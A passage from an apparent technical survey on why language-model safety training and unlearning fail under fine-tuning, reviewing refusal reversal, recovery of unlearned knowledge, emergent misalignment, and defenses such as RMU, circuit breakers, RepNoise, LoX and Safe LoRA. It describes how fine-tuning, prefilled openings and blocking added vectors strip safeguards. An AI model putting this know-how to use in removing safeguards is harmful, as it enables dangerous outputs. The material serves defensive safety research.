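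Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B extra safety training until their attack success rate was zero on the same 330 requests. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples then raised it to between 59.6% and 85.7%. Using 10,000 safety examples instead of 256 reduced the damage only somewhat. The Llama models also lost about 14 to 16 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so the fine-tuning did fairly heavy damage to their general ability too. Qwen lost only 3 to 5 points, but its attack success rate still reached 67.5% or more.

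### A worked example of an edit and its reversal

To compare the possible causes, suppose that a model's later layers use the component of the hidden state along one direction $r$ as a refusal score, and the model refuses whenever the score is above zero. Before any edit, every input scores -1, so the model answers everything. A safety edit then adds 2 to the score for each unit of the hidden state along a "danger" direction $d$. This edit is the rank-one weight change $\Delta W = 2\, r d^\top$, and adding $-2\, r d^\top$ cancels it.

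| Component along $d$ | Score before the edit | Score after the edit | Score after the opposite change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | -1 | 5 | -1 |
| 0 | -1 | -1 | -1 |

In a larger model the vectors $r$ and $d$ are longer, but the reversal still has rank one.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples would quickly produce this reversal. A training step changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, and the effect of the edited weights is proportional to the input's component along $d$. Training the model to answer a prompt with component 3 therefore works directly against the edit. Training on a harmless prompt, with component 0, doesn't affect the edit, so this worked example wrongly predicts that harmless data does no damage.

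Refusals can also stop in a second way, which harmless data could cause. Ordinary instruction data contains no refusals, so training on it favors answering. Suppose that this training lowers the refusal score of every input by 6. The harmless input falls from -1 to -7, and the model still answers it. The dangerous input falls from 5 to -1, so the model now answers that too. The edit is still in the weights, but the drop in score outweighs its effect.

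### Suppressed knowledge comes back

Both reversals work only if the model still has the ability to help. Unlearning is meant to remove that ability, so unlearned models provide a harder test of whether anything survives.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that separates recovering knowledge from teaching it again. They made a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events. They then fine-tuned it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. The year of one event says almost nothing about the year of another, so any recovery on the held-out facts must come from information still in the weights. Formally, if $Y$ is the answer to a question and $U(\theta)$ is the model's weights after unlearning, complete removal means that the two share no information:

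$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0.$$

Researchers applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and then fine-tuned the unlearned models. They measured recovery as an unlearned model's accuracy on held-out facts divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. For knowledge from pretraining, recovery was at least 88% with every method. More aggressive unlearning didn't solve the problem. In one experiment, it reduced accuracy on knowledge the researchers wanted to keep to 25%, and most of the "forgotten" knowledge still came back.

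Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them. With two of the three unlearning methods, recovery stayed below 35%. Guessing among four answers would give at least 25% on this measure, so those methods came close to removing the facts. This was only one dataset, but the result suggests that a method can look much better on recently taught facts than on the pretraining knowledge that developers worry about.

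An attacker can recover removed facts without having a sample of them. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on loosely related public text that didn't contain the answers. GPT-4 rated one unlearned model's answers to questions about hazardous knowledge at 1.27 out of 10 on average. After the fine-tuning, the average rose to 6.2, close to its level before unlearning.

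A simpler experiment in the same paper suggests how this happens. The researchers taught a model lists of first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" appeared together, then made it unlearn the lists. Next they trained it on text that always stopped at "Anthony". The model started producing "Mark" again too, although the new text never included that name. When the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, "Mark" returned in every test after 17 training steps. It returned in 23% of tests when the pair had appeared three times, and in none when the pair had appeared once. Unlearning had made each name less likely without removing the association between them.

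*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) disputes part of this explanation. It finds that a shared topic has only a limited effect, that similar sentence structure matters more, and that varying the sentence structure during unlearning suppresses this kind of relearning. Under both explanations, the knowledge was still in the model after ordinary unlearning.

Refusal may survive fine-tuning in a similar way. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* that signals in the attention layers that distinguish safe from unsafe replies stayed nearly the same after fine-tuning. When they added the original model's safety directions back in, the rate of harmful answers fell from 60% to below 1%, while the share of requests the model responded to fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%. A strong push toward refusal might have reduced harmful answers even if the original refusal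 mechanism were gone, but it would probably have blocked many more ordinary requests. The method does not protect against an attacker, who can leave the directions out.

### Refusal in the first few words

Fine-tuning can override refusals so quickly partly because they take effect mainly in the first few tokens of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared chat models with their base versions, token by token, on harmful answers. Their predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

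The opening of a reply largely determines whether the model refuses. The base version of Llama-2, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Starting its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the figure to 2.1%, because the model had learned in pretraining that text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore succeed by changing only the opening.

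Training also does little to teach a model more than that. People who write example replies don't start them with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal gets almost no training in recovering from a harmful opening. Once enough of a harmful answer was already in place, chat models continued it more than half the time.

In harmful fine-tuning, the same first few tokens produce the largest weight changes because they have the largest errors at the start of training. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Qi and colleagues also found that refusals lasted longer when they limited how far fine-tuning could shift the model's predictions for the first tokens. This is better evidence than the timing alone that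 these tokens play a causal role. However, the limit only works if whoever does the training applies it.

The result for the base model also weakens one of Guo and colleagues' arguments. They found that supplying a refusal as the opening of the response cut a fine-tuned Llama model's attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1%, and they infer that its safety training was still intact. But the same method works on a base model, which never had safety training. Training on ten safety examples also brought the rate back to zero. This is more suggestive of intact safety training, but a comparison with a base model trained on the same ten examples would be needed to rule out that the model had simply learned to refuse from them.

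Guo and colleagues' best evidence comes from converting the hidden state at each layer into scores for possible next words. After harmless fine-tuning, the scores for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the scores for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. This resembles the second reversal in the worked example, where the edit remains but something else outweighs it. They also copied the final layer's hidden state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal words had held. This result adds little because the next word depends almost entirely on that hidden state, so copying it would restore most of the lead whatever caused the change.

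One remedy is to extend refusal training past the first few tokens of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the safety training and suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100. The models became better at resisting harmful openings supplied by someone else. Resisting fine-tuning is harder, because it can change how the model predicts the later tokens as well.

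### The safety basin

Another explanation is that fine-tuning moves the weights too far. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, added random changes of increasing size to the weights of four chat models. Refusals held up until the changes reached a certain size and then collapsed almost at once, whereas general ability declined gradually. They call the region where refusals hold up a "safety basin" and argue that fine-tuning breaks safety by moving the weights out of it. All four models had an attack success rate of 2.5% or less before any change, but their basins differed in size, so a low rate at release is a poor guide to how much change a model's refusals can withstand.

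*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this idea to guarantee a minimum level of safety after fine-tuning. It finds that Qwen2.5-7B stays safe on average when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 is added to every weight. The minimum it derives from this result depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights. A wider basin gives a stronger guarantee.

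Random noise is a gentle test, however. Across 7 billion weights, noise of this size moves the model a total distance of about

$$0.003 \times \sqrt{7 \times 10^9} \approx 250.$$

A random move typically shifts the model by only 0.003 along any single direction chosen in advance. A model can therefore survive a long random move but fail after a much shorter one in the wrong direction. Fine-tuning doesn't move the model at random, so the width of the basin along random directions is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning the model can take.

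### How harmless training reaches the wrong direction

It isn't obvious why harmless training would move a model's weights in a dangerous direction. If refusal depended on 100 sensitive directions among 7 billion, a random update would put only about one part in 70 million of its squared length into them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of how training that starts at right angles to the sensitive directions can still curve into them.

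A two-weight example shows how. Let $x$ be a weight that matters for the new task and $y$ one that matters for safety, both starting at zero, and let the error on the new task be

$$L(x, y) = -x - cxy.$$

At the start the slope along $y$ is zero, so training changes only $x$. Once $x$ is above zero, the slope along $y$ is $-cx$, and training begins to move $y$ too. After a short time $t$, $x$ is about $t$ and $y$ is about $ct^2/2$. If the damage to safety is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda y^2$, where $\lambda$ is how sensitive safety is to $y$, it comes to

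$$\tfrac{1}{8}\lambda c^2 t^4.$$

Training for twice as long does sixteen times the damage, which would look like a sudden failure after little early damage. A method that checks only the first step would miss it.

The theory applies only if safety depends on a few sensitive directions and the new task bends training toward them. Springer and colleagues confirmed the first condition, but measuring the second (the size of $c$) would have taken too much computation. They instead measured how much the final weight change from each fine-tuning run overlapped with the sensitive directions. This overlap mostly separated the more damaging datasets from the harmless ones with full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA. The theory therefore shows that training on harmless data can drift into damaging safety, but not that this drift is the usual cause of the damage.

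Fine-tuning does more damage when the examples' updates conflict with safety training, but conflict isn't necessary for the damage to occur. Other researchers blame particular examples that conflict, and Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the 100 harmless examples that conflicted least. In one Llama model, fine-tuning on these still raised the attack success rate from zero to 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for random examples.

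### A pull back toward the base model

Fine-tuning may also return a model to its behavior before safety training. In 2024, Ji and colleagues proposed that language models are "elastic", meaning that safety training moves a model away from what it learned in pretraining and further training lets it move back. Pretraining uses far more text than safety training, so its effects should be harder to undo.

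Research on a side effect of fine-tuning offers some support. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, and the models began giving malicious replies to unrelated questions, an effect they named "emergent misalignment". *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) argues that the narrow training had worn away the earlier safety training and that nothing new had emerged. Giordani compared the base, chat and insecure-code versions of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The chat version assigned a very low probability to a harmful reply, while the base and insecure-code versions assigned it much higher probabilities that were very similar to each other.

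Betley and colleagues had found that training on the same insecure code did not cause the side effect when users had requested it for teaching. Giordani also compared these two datasets and found that they pushed the weights in different and sometimes opposite directions. This fits his view that the model responds to the apparent intent behind the code. But he subtracted the average push before comparing the datasets, which can make them look more opposed than they are, and he doesn't present the result as definitive proof.

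If fine-tuning returned a chat model completely to its base model, the chat model would also lose its ability to follow instructions. The models that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned kept that ability, possibly because the fine-tuning data consisted of answers to instructions. Fine-tuning seems to gradually weaken behaviors that the new data doesn't include, and harmless data rarely includes refusals.

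### Whether more directions would help

Even if fine-tuning undoes safety edits because they use few directions, an edit with many directions may not last longer. If the developer in the worked example gives each of 100 kinds of dangerous request its own danger direction and output direction, the edit and its exact reversal both have rank 100. But harmful examples of one kind would push against only one of the 100 pieces.

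But suppose a later layer adds the hundred outputs together into one refusal score. Lowering that score by 6 ends refusals of all 100 kinds and leaves every piece of the edit in place. Extra directions help only if no later step combines them. Current models seem to have such a step, because the harmful examples in Yang and colleagues' tests ended refusals in categories and languages that the examples didn't cover. Nakamura's toy networks, where edits of equal rank differed in durability, also suggest that extra directions aren't enough by themselves.

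In tests by Guo and colleagues, LoRA did less damage than full fine-tuning, even though it can represent the reversal of a low-rank edit. After 100 harmless examples, the attack success rate of the Llama model with the most safety training was 11.0% with LoRA and 59.6% with full fine-tuning. After 5,000 examples, the rates were 31.2% and 67.6%. The low rank of LoRA's updates therefore doesn't fully explain how fine-tuning affects safety edits. Harmless data did little to push training toward the reversal. LoRA also preserved much more of the model's general knowledge, so it probably disturbed the model less overall.

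How far fine-tuning must move the weights to undo an edit matters more than the edit's rank, provided the distance is measured along the path that training actually takes. In relearning experiments by Hu and colleagues, models that had moved further from the original during unlearning were harder to restore. The same researchers warn that unlearning with LoRA, which makes low-rank edits, is especially easy to reverse. That would favor high-rank edits, but their average scores don't clearly support the warning. Relearning raised the average score from 1.67 to 5.2 after unlearning with LoRA, and from 1.27 to 6.2 in their example of unlearning with all the weights.

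Distance can only delay an attacker who has time and suitable data. Whether the attacker eventually recovers the ability depends on whether it survived in the weights. In Deeb and Roger's tests, pretraining knowledge came back even after unlearning had badly damaged the rest of the model. The invented birthdays mostly did not come back, because two of the methods had left little of them in the weights to recover.

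## Reshaping hidden representations before release

Ordinary safety training rewards a model for its outputs and places no direct constraint on its hidden states. It can therefore succeed by changing the first few words of an answer and little else. Several groups of researchers have written the hidden states into the training loss, hoping to change how a model processes dangerous text as well as how it replies. Many of these losses have the same outline:

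$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{change}}(\text{dangerous text}) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(\text{harmless text}).$$

The first term moves hidden states on dangerous text away from their original values. The second holds hidden states on harmless text in place, and $\alpha$ balances the two. The methods differ in where they move the hidden states and in which attacks they were designed to resist. Several were designed to resist only hostile prompts.

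### RMU and the random vector

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) along with the WMDP tests. Before training, they choose a random unit vector $u$ and a large number $c$, and keep both fixed. Let $h(x)$ be the original model's hidden state for a token $x$ at one chosen layer, and $h'(x)$ the edited model's. The loss is

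$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h'(x) - c\,u\rVert^2}_{\text{dangerous text}} + \alpha\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h'(x) - h(x)\rVert^2}_{\text{harmless text}}.$$

The first term pushes the hidden state of every token in dangerous text toward the same very long vector. Later layers seem unable to process such long hidden states, so the model produces gibberish. The second term penalizes any change to the hidden states of harmless text. The researchers used Wikipedia articles as the harmless text and updated only three neighboring layers.

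RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP-Bio from 63.7% to 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The best of three older unlearning methods lowered the WMDP-Bio score only to 43.8% and left the model barely able to hold a conversation. RMU also removed some harmless knowledge. An early version cut Zephyr's score on MMLU's virology questions from 52.4% to 22.9%, though its college biology score barely fell. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Unlearning* (2025) argues that such methods disturb hidden states without regard to which features they contain, and proposes a more selective version.

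Li and colleagues also looked for knowledge the model might still hold. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on hidden states, recovered the answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated search for jailbreak prompts succeeded against the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but failed against the edited version after 2,500. That search used only one prompt on biology and one on cybersecurity.

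An informal research note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, reached a less favorable conclusion by examining the edited Zephyr model. On dangerous prompts, the length of the model's hidden states jumped at the layer that RMU had trained. Blocking the added vectors, one for biology and one for cybersecurity, let the model write coherently about dangerous topics again without any further training. It regained about 71% of its lost accuracy on WMDP-Bio and 45% on the cybersecurity test. By Li and colleagues' figures, 71% would mean a rise from about 31% to 54% on WMDP-Bio.

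Much of RMU's effect therefore came from a single direction per topic, as with refusal in many chat models. Blocking the vectors did not undo the rest of the effect. The note suggests that RMU had redirected neurons that used to contribute useful information, but tests of this idea were inconclusive. In a reply, one of RMU's developers wondered whether RMU should still count as unlearning.

### Circuit breakers

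A fixed target vector isn't necessary. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, require only that the new hidden state for harmful text be perpendicular to the old one. They call this representation rerouting. If $x_s$ is harmful text and $x_r$ is text whose processing should stay the same, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \max\bigl(0, \cos(h(x_s), h'(x_s))\bigr) + c_r \lVert h(x_r) - h'(x_r)\rVert.$$

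For example, if the original hidden state for harmful text is $(3, 4)$, then $(4, -3)$ and $(40, -30)$ both reduce the first term to zero. The loss doesn't constrain length, and the hidden states often became much longer. During training, $c_s$ falls to half its starting value while $c_r$ rises from zero to that same value, so the early steps mostly break harmful processing and the later steps also protect ordinary ability.

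A model that already refuses harmful requests rarely enters the states that produce harmful answers, so Zou and colleagues removed the requests from many of the harmful training examples and kept only the answers. This trains the model to stop giving a harmful answer even after something has bypassed its refusal.

They tested the method on direct requests and nine kinds of attack, including jailbreak prompts, harmful openings supplied by the attacker, and direct interference with hidden states. The average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3 8B. An attack that shifted the hidden states along refusal directions succeeded 91.2% of the time against the original Llama and 8.7% against the edited one. Scores for general ability barely changed, although the Llama model's refusal rate on a set of ordinary conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

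Zou and colleagues describe rerouting as removing a model's ability to produce harmful outputs. Their main experiments don't show that the ability is gone, because they include no further training after the edit. Another of their experiments suggests that rerouting may work partly like a detector built into the weights. They left the original Llama's weights unchanged, trained a small classifier to recognize harmful hidden states, and stopped the reply whenever it detected one. Across five test conditions, this lowered the average attack success rate from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for rerouting. If rerouting does work this way, later training could disable the detector while leaving the harmful knowledge intact.

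### Contrastive representation learning

The circuit-breaker loss says where harmful hidden states should not be, but little about where they should go. They could end up close to harmless ones, for instance. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, address this with a method called contrastive representation learning (CRL), which compares distances. Let $m$ be the average of the new hidden states for a batch of harmful examples, $d$ a measure of distance and $k$ a required margin. The harmful part of the loss is

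$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max\bigl(0,\; d(h'(x_s), m) - d(h'(x_s), h(x_s)) + k\bigr).$$

This loss reaches zero once the new hidden state is closer to the harmful average than to its own old value by at least the margin. If those distances are 2 and 5 and the margin is 1, the sum is 2 - 5 + 1 = -2 and the loss is zero. A matching term for harmless text keeps each hidden state near its old value and away from the harmful average. A third term keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original ones. The hidden states for harmful text should form a separate cluster, which encourages the model to give the same sort of reply to all harmful text.

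Simko and colleagues also search for difficult examples during training. They insert a small attack module at a random layer, train it to elicit harmful answers, and use the resulting hidden states as harmful examples. For Llama 3 8B, they report that CRL lowered the attack success rate from 29% to 5% against attacks on the embeddings and from 14% to 0% against a strong automated prompt attack. Their stated goal is to make harmful replies unlikely for any input tokens or embeddings, which does not cover fine-tuning because fine-tuning changes the weights.

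### The smallest edit that changes an answer

In *Machine Unlearning Meets Adversarial Robustness via Constrained Interventions on LLMs*, Rezkellah and Dakhmouche (2025) look for the smallest weight change that makes a model safe. They try three versions. One makes refusal phrases more likely, and another makes harmful words less likely under the worst possible prompt. The third, which worked best, keeps a layer's output at least $\varepsilon$ away from the embedding $c$ of each forbidden concept.

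For one forbidden concept and a layer that multiplies its input $h$ by $W$, the third version has an exact solution. Let $r = Wh - c$ be the gap between the output and the concept. If the gap is shorter than $\varepsilon$, the required change is

$$\Delta W = \frac{\varepsilon - \lVert r\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert^2\,\lVert r\rVert}\; r h^\top.$$

Multiplying this by $h$ gives a vector of length $\varepsilon - \lVert r\rVert$ pointing directly away from the concept, so the new output is exactly $\varepsilon$ from it. The method handles several concepts by repeatedly applying the correction for whichever one is closest.

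On a standard set of harmful requests, this lowered the attack success rate from 11% to 0% for Llama-3.1 8B and from 30% to 5.9% for Mistral 7B. But an attack counted as successful only if the model produced the exact forbidden word or sentence, so a harmful answer worded differently would have counted as a success for the defense. One list of forbidden words included "justice", "fear" and "discipline". Suppressing such common words could harm a model's general ability, but the paper includes no test of this. As evidence of unlearning, it reports that forbidden text became somewhat less predictable to the models, though a model could easily show that change and still know the subject. In one Llama test, perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, rose from 10.1 to 13.

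Rezkellah and Dakhmouche didn't test whether their edits survive later fine-tuning, and the design gives little reason to expect that they would. Each correction has rank one, so an opposite rank-one change cancels it. The method also makes the edit as small as possible, which minimizes how far training would have to move the weights to undo it.

### Training under disturbed hidden states

Another approach is to make the safe answer survive even when something disturbs the hidden states. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) treats a model as two parts: $f_\theta$ turns the prompt $x$ into hidden states, and $g_\theta$ turns those into predictions. Given a safe reply $y$ and a harmful reply $\tilde{y}$ to the same prompt, one can write the training as

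$$\min_\theta\; L\bigl(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta^*),\, y\bigr), \qquad \delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L\bigl(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}\bigr).$$

The second expression finds the disturbance $\delta^*$, of length at most $\varepsilon$, that most increases the likelihood of the harmful reply. The first trains the model to give the safe reply despite that disturbance. Searching over hidden states can cover failures that no known prompt produces. But the weights stay fixed during the search, so the disturbance at best approximates the effect of fine-tuning.

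In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) considered companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. They found that harmful examples in such data shift the model's hidden states, an effect they call "harmful embedding drift". Vaccine prepares the model for this drift by disturbing its hidden states during safety training. Each training step needs two passes through the model (*Targeted Vaccine*, 2024). The first finds the small disturbance that most increases the loss on the safety data, and the second trains the model with that disturbance added at every layer.

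A short calculation shows the effect on hidden states. If $g$ is the slope of the safety loss $L$ with respect to a hidden state $h$, then for a small disturbance $e$ of length at most $\rho$,

$$\max_{\lVert e\rVert \le \rho} L(h + e) \approx L(h) + \rho\,\lVert g\rVert.$$

Training against the worst disturbance therefore also reduces $\lVert g\rVert$, which makes the safe answer less sensitive to changes in the hidden state. This requires extra memory to store disturbances and slopes for all layers. *Targeted Vaccine* tries to reduce memory use by disturbing only some layers.

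This gives some protection against fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changes an early layer and the hidden states shift by less than $\rho$, Vaccine has trained the later layers to tolerate the shift. But fine-tuning changes the later layers too, so they may lose that tolerance. An attacker can also keep training until the shift exceeds $\rho$. Vaccine therefore protects better against a customer whose data contains a few harmful examples than against someone who has downloaded the weights and can train on nothing but harmful text.

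### Same hidden states, different training speeds

Fine-tuning undoes circuit breakers and CRL, but their developers set out to stop hostile inputs, and a company that keeps its weights private can still use them for that. Li and colleagues also designed RMU for closed models. They wanted a company to apply it after any customer fine-tuning and before anyone could use the result, so that the company makes the final change to the weights. When they fine-tuned an unlearned Mistral 7B on cybersecurity text, its WMDP-Cyber score recovered, and they acknowledge that RMU does not prevent relearning in open models.

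All these losses specify the hidden states at release but not how quickly fine-tuning can move them. For example, a tiny model might turn an input of 1 into a hidden state $a$ and then into an output $ab$, where an output of 1 is the harmful answer. Suppose two versions of this model both have $a = 0$, but $b$ is 10 in one and 0.1 in the other. They have the same hidden state and the same output, so a loss based on hidden states or outputs is the same for both.

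An attacker then trains both versions to give the harmful answer, using the error $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab - 1)^2$ and a learning rate $\eta$. The first step raises $a$ by $\eta b$ and the output by $\eta b^2$, which is $100\eta$ in one version and $0.01\eta$ in the other. One version therefore starts learning the harmful answer 10,000 times as fast as the other. A developer who minimizes only a hidden-state loss could end up with either version. The circuit-breaker loss, for instance, does not favor one perpendicular hidden state over another, even if training could reverse one of them almost at once.

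### RepNoise and depth

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, designed a method, RepNoise, for attackers who have the weights. They define success partly by the number of training steps an attack needs, and they want the model to remain trainable on harmless tasks. RepNoise has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}.$$

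The stability term is the ordinary prediction error on harmless text. The ascent term is the prediction error on harmful answers, and its minus sign means that training increases this error. The noise term measures how much the hidden states on harmful text differ from Gaussian noise, and RepNoise applies it layer by layer.

The noise term is there because a model can get worse at producing harmful answers by changing only its last few layers. The earlier layers would still contain everything needed to produce them. Let $X$ be the harmful text, $Z$ the hidden states and $Y$ the output. Information about the text can reach the output only through the hidden states, so

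$$I(X; Y) \le I(X; Z).$$

If the hidden states contained no information about the harmful text, the output couldn't depend on that text. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore classes RepNoise as a defense that tries to remove harmful information instead of only keeping outputs safe.

In practice, the noise term is weaker than this argument requires because it compares only the overall distribution of harmful hidden states with noise. Each text could in principle have its own fixed hidden state, which would preserve the information, while the whole collection looked random. RepNoise appears to remove only part of the information. A linear probe was worse at telling harmful from harmless text after RepNoise, but the two kinds of text remained separable along one of the main directions in the last layer.

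In the RepNoise paper's own tests, the method nevertheless did much better than the alternatives. Each attack fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at one of three learning rates, and the model's answers were then scored for harmfulness from 0 to 1. The undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the score with RepNoise stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. Without the noise term, the score reached 0.77, and Vaccine helped only against the weakest attack. RepNoise hardly changed the model's general ability, and the defended model learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the original did. RepNoise did not make the model better at resisting hostile prompts, so it complements methods that do, such as circuit breakers.

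Rosati and colleagues attribute the resistance to depth, meaning that RepNoise changes all the layers. They tested this by freezing some layers while applying the defense and then attacking the result:

| Layers frozen during the defense | 1,000 harmful examples | 10,000 harmful examples | 1,000 examples, learning rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Last layer | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
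| Layers 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Layers 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Layers 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| No defense at all | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The early layers clearly matter, but depth can't explain all the results. Freezing only the last layer badly weakened the defense against 10,000 examples, while freezing the last twelve layers, including that one, did not. The defense may vary a lot from run to run, and the researchers say it is sensitive to its settings.

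A comparison with an untrained model also raises doubts about the explanation. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned a model with random weights on the same 10,000 examples, and it scored 0.82 to 0.86. That model started with no knowledge of harmful subjects, so part of its score must come from text that merely resembles a harmful answer. The RepNoise model scored no higher than 0.13 after the same training. Missing information alone can't make a model harder to train than one that starts with no information, so RepNoise probably also leaves the weights at a point where training on harmful text is slow, at least at these learning rates.

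The developers report limits to the protection. It held for categories of harm left out of the defense if they came from the same dataset, but a different set of harmful questions could break it. Harmless training may also weaken it. After the defended model had learned one of the five writing tasks, an attack that normally reached 0.08 reached 0.27. Higher learning rates and more data can also defeat the protection.

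### LoX and distance

Low-rank extrapolation (LoX) requires no training. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, take the weight change $\Delta W$ that safety training made to each matrix and enlarge its most important part:

$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W + \alpha\, U_k U_k^\top \Delta W.$$

The columns of $U_k$ are the first $k$ output directions of $\Delta W$, ordered by singular value. Multiplying by $U_k U_k^\top$ keeps only the part of $\Delta W$ that writes to those directions. The researchers set $k$ to the smallest number of directions that reproduced the model's original safety. For their main Llama-2-7B model, six per matrix were enough, and they set $\alpha$ to 1.25, which multiplies the part of $\Delta W$ in those directions by 2.25.

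This should move the model farther from the point where refusals fail. In the earlier worked example, the safety edit raised a dangerous prompt's refusal score from -1 to 5, and fine-tuning that lowered every score by 6 ended the refusal. LoX would make the edit 2.25 times as large, which would raise the score to 12.5, and the same fine-tuning would leave it at 6.5. Exactly reversing the edit would still take only a rank-one change, but that change would have to be more than twice as large.

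Perin and colleagues based LoX on the idea that fine-tuning counteracts the main directions of the safety change. They measured the share of the total weight change that lies in those directions, and found that refusals weakened more in models where fine-tuning reduced this share more. But the share can also fall because fine-tuning adds changes in other directions. For example, if safety training moved the weights by 3 inside the main directions and 1 outside, the share inside is $3/\sqrt{10}$, or 95%. If fine-tuning then adds another 3 outside, the share falls to $3/5$, or 60%, although the safety change is intact. The measurement therefore doesn't show whether fine-tuning reverses the safety change or outweighs it, though LoX could help in both cases.

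These are the attack success rates after fine-tuning the main Llama model:

| Fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 52% | 7% |
| About 10 conversations written to weaken refusals | 84.3% | 42.3% |
| About 100 openly harmful examples | 63% | 9% |

LoX barely reduced the model's usefulness. Accuracy on the mathematics task after fine-tuning was 36.5% with LoX and 37.1% without it. Enlarging only the top directions also worked better than enlarging the whole change, which made the model produce nonsense sooner.

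The benefit depended on how thorough the original safety training had been. In a Llama model with about a third as much safety training, LoX raised the attack success rate from 69.3% to 81.3% after fine-tuning on the conversations written to weaken refusals. In a Mistral model, it lowered the rate from 36.6% to 3.3% after fine-tuning on those conversations, but only from 69% to 66% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. The hostile datasets used to test LoX were all tiny, whereas RepNoise was tested against up to 10,000 harmful examples, about a hundred times as many.

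To explain why LoX works, Perin and colleagues mapped how the attack success rate varies as the model's weights change. They found that LoX moves the model from a narrow safe region to a wide, flat one. One of the map's two axes follows actual fine-tuning, which makes it more informative than a map of random changes. But that fine-tuning used harmless data, and training on harmful examples may take the model out of the safe region by a shorter route.

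Distance also delays an attack less when each training step is larger. If an attack has to move the weights a distance $D$ and each step covers about $\eta G$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $G$ is the size of the slope, it needs roughly $D / (\eta G)$ steps. Doubling the distance doubles the number of steps, but an attacker can cancel that by doubling the learning rate. At the highest learning rate that Perin and colleagues tried on the mathematics data, the model with LoX was no safer than the one without it, and at one point it was less safe. Steps that are too large ruin the model, so the protection from distance depends on how large a step an attacker can take and still end up with a useful model.

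## Restricting weight updates during fine-tuning

Developers apply LoX and RepNoise before anyone else trains the model. A company that fine-tunes models on its own servers can also restrict the training itself. It can correct weight changes after training, penalize some changes during training, or prevent them entirely.

### Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, correct a LoRA update after training and need no extra data to do it. For each weight matrix, they subtract the base model's weights from those of the chat model:

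$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}.$$

They treat the output directions of $V$ as the safe ones. The matrix

$$\hat{C} = V (V^\top V)^{-1} V^\top$$

keeps the part of an update that writes to those directions and discards the rest. The method then measures the cosine similarity between the update $\Delta W$ and its projection $\hat{C}\Delta W$. If the similarity is below a threshold $\tau$, the projection replaces the update. Otherwise the update stays as it is.

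For example, suppose a matrix consists of one column with two weights. They are $(0.50, 0.30)$ in the base model and $(0.51, 0.32)$ in the chat model, so

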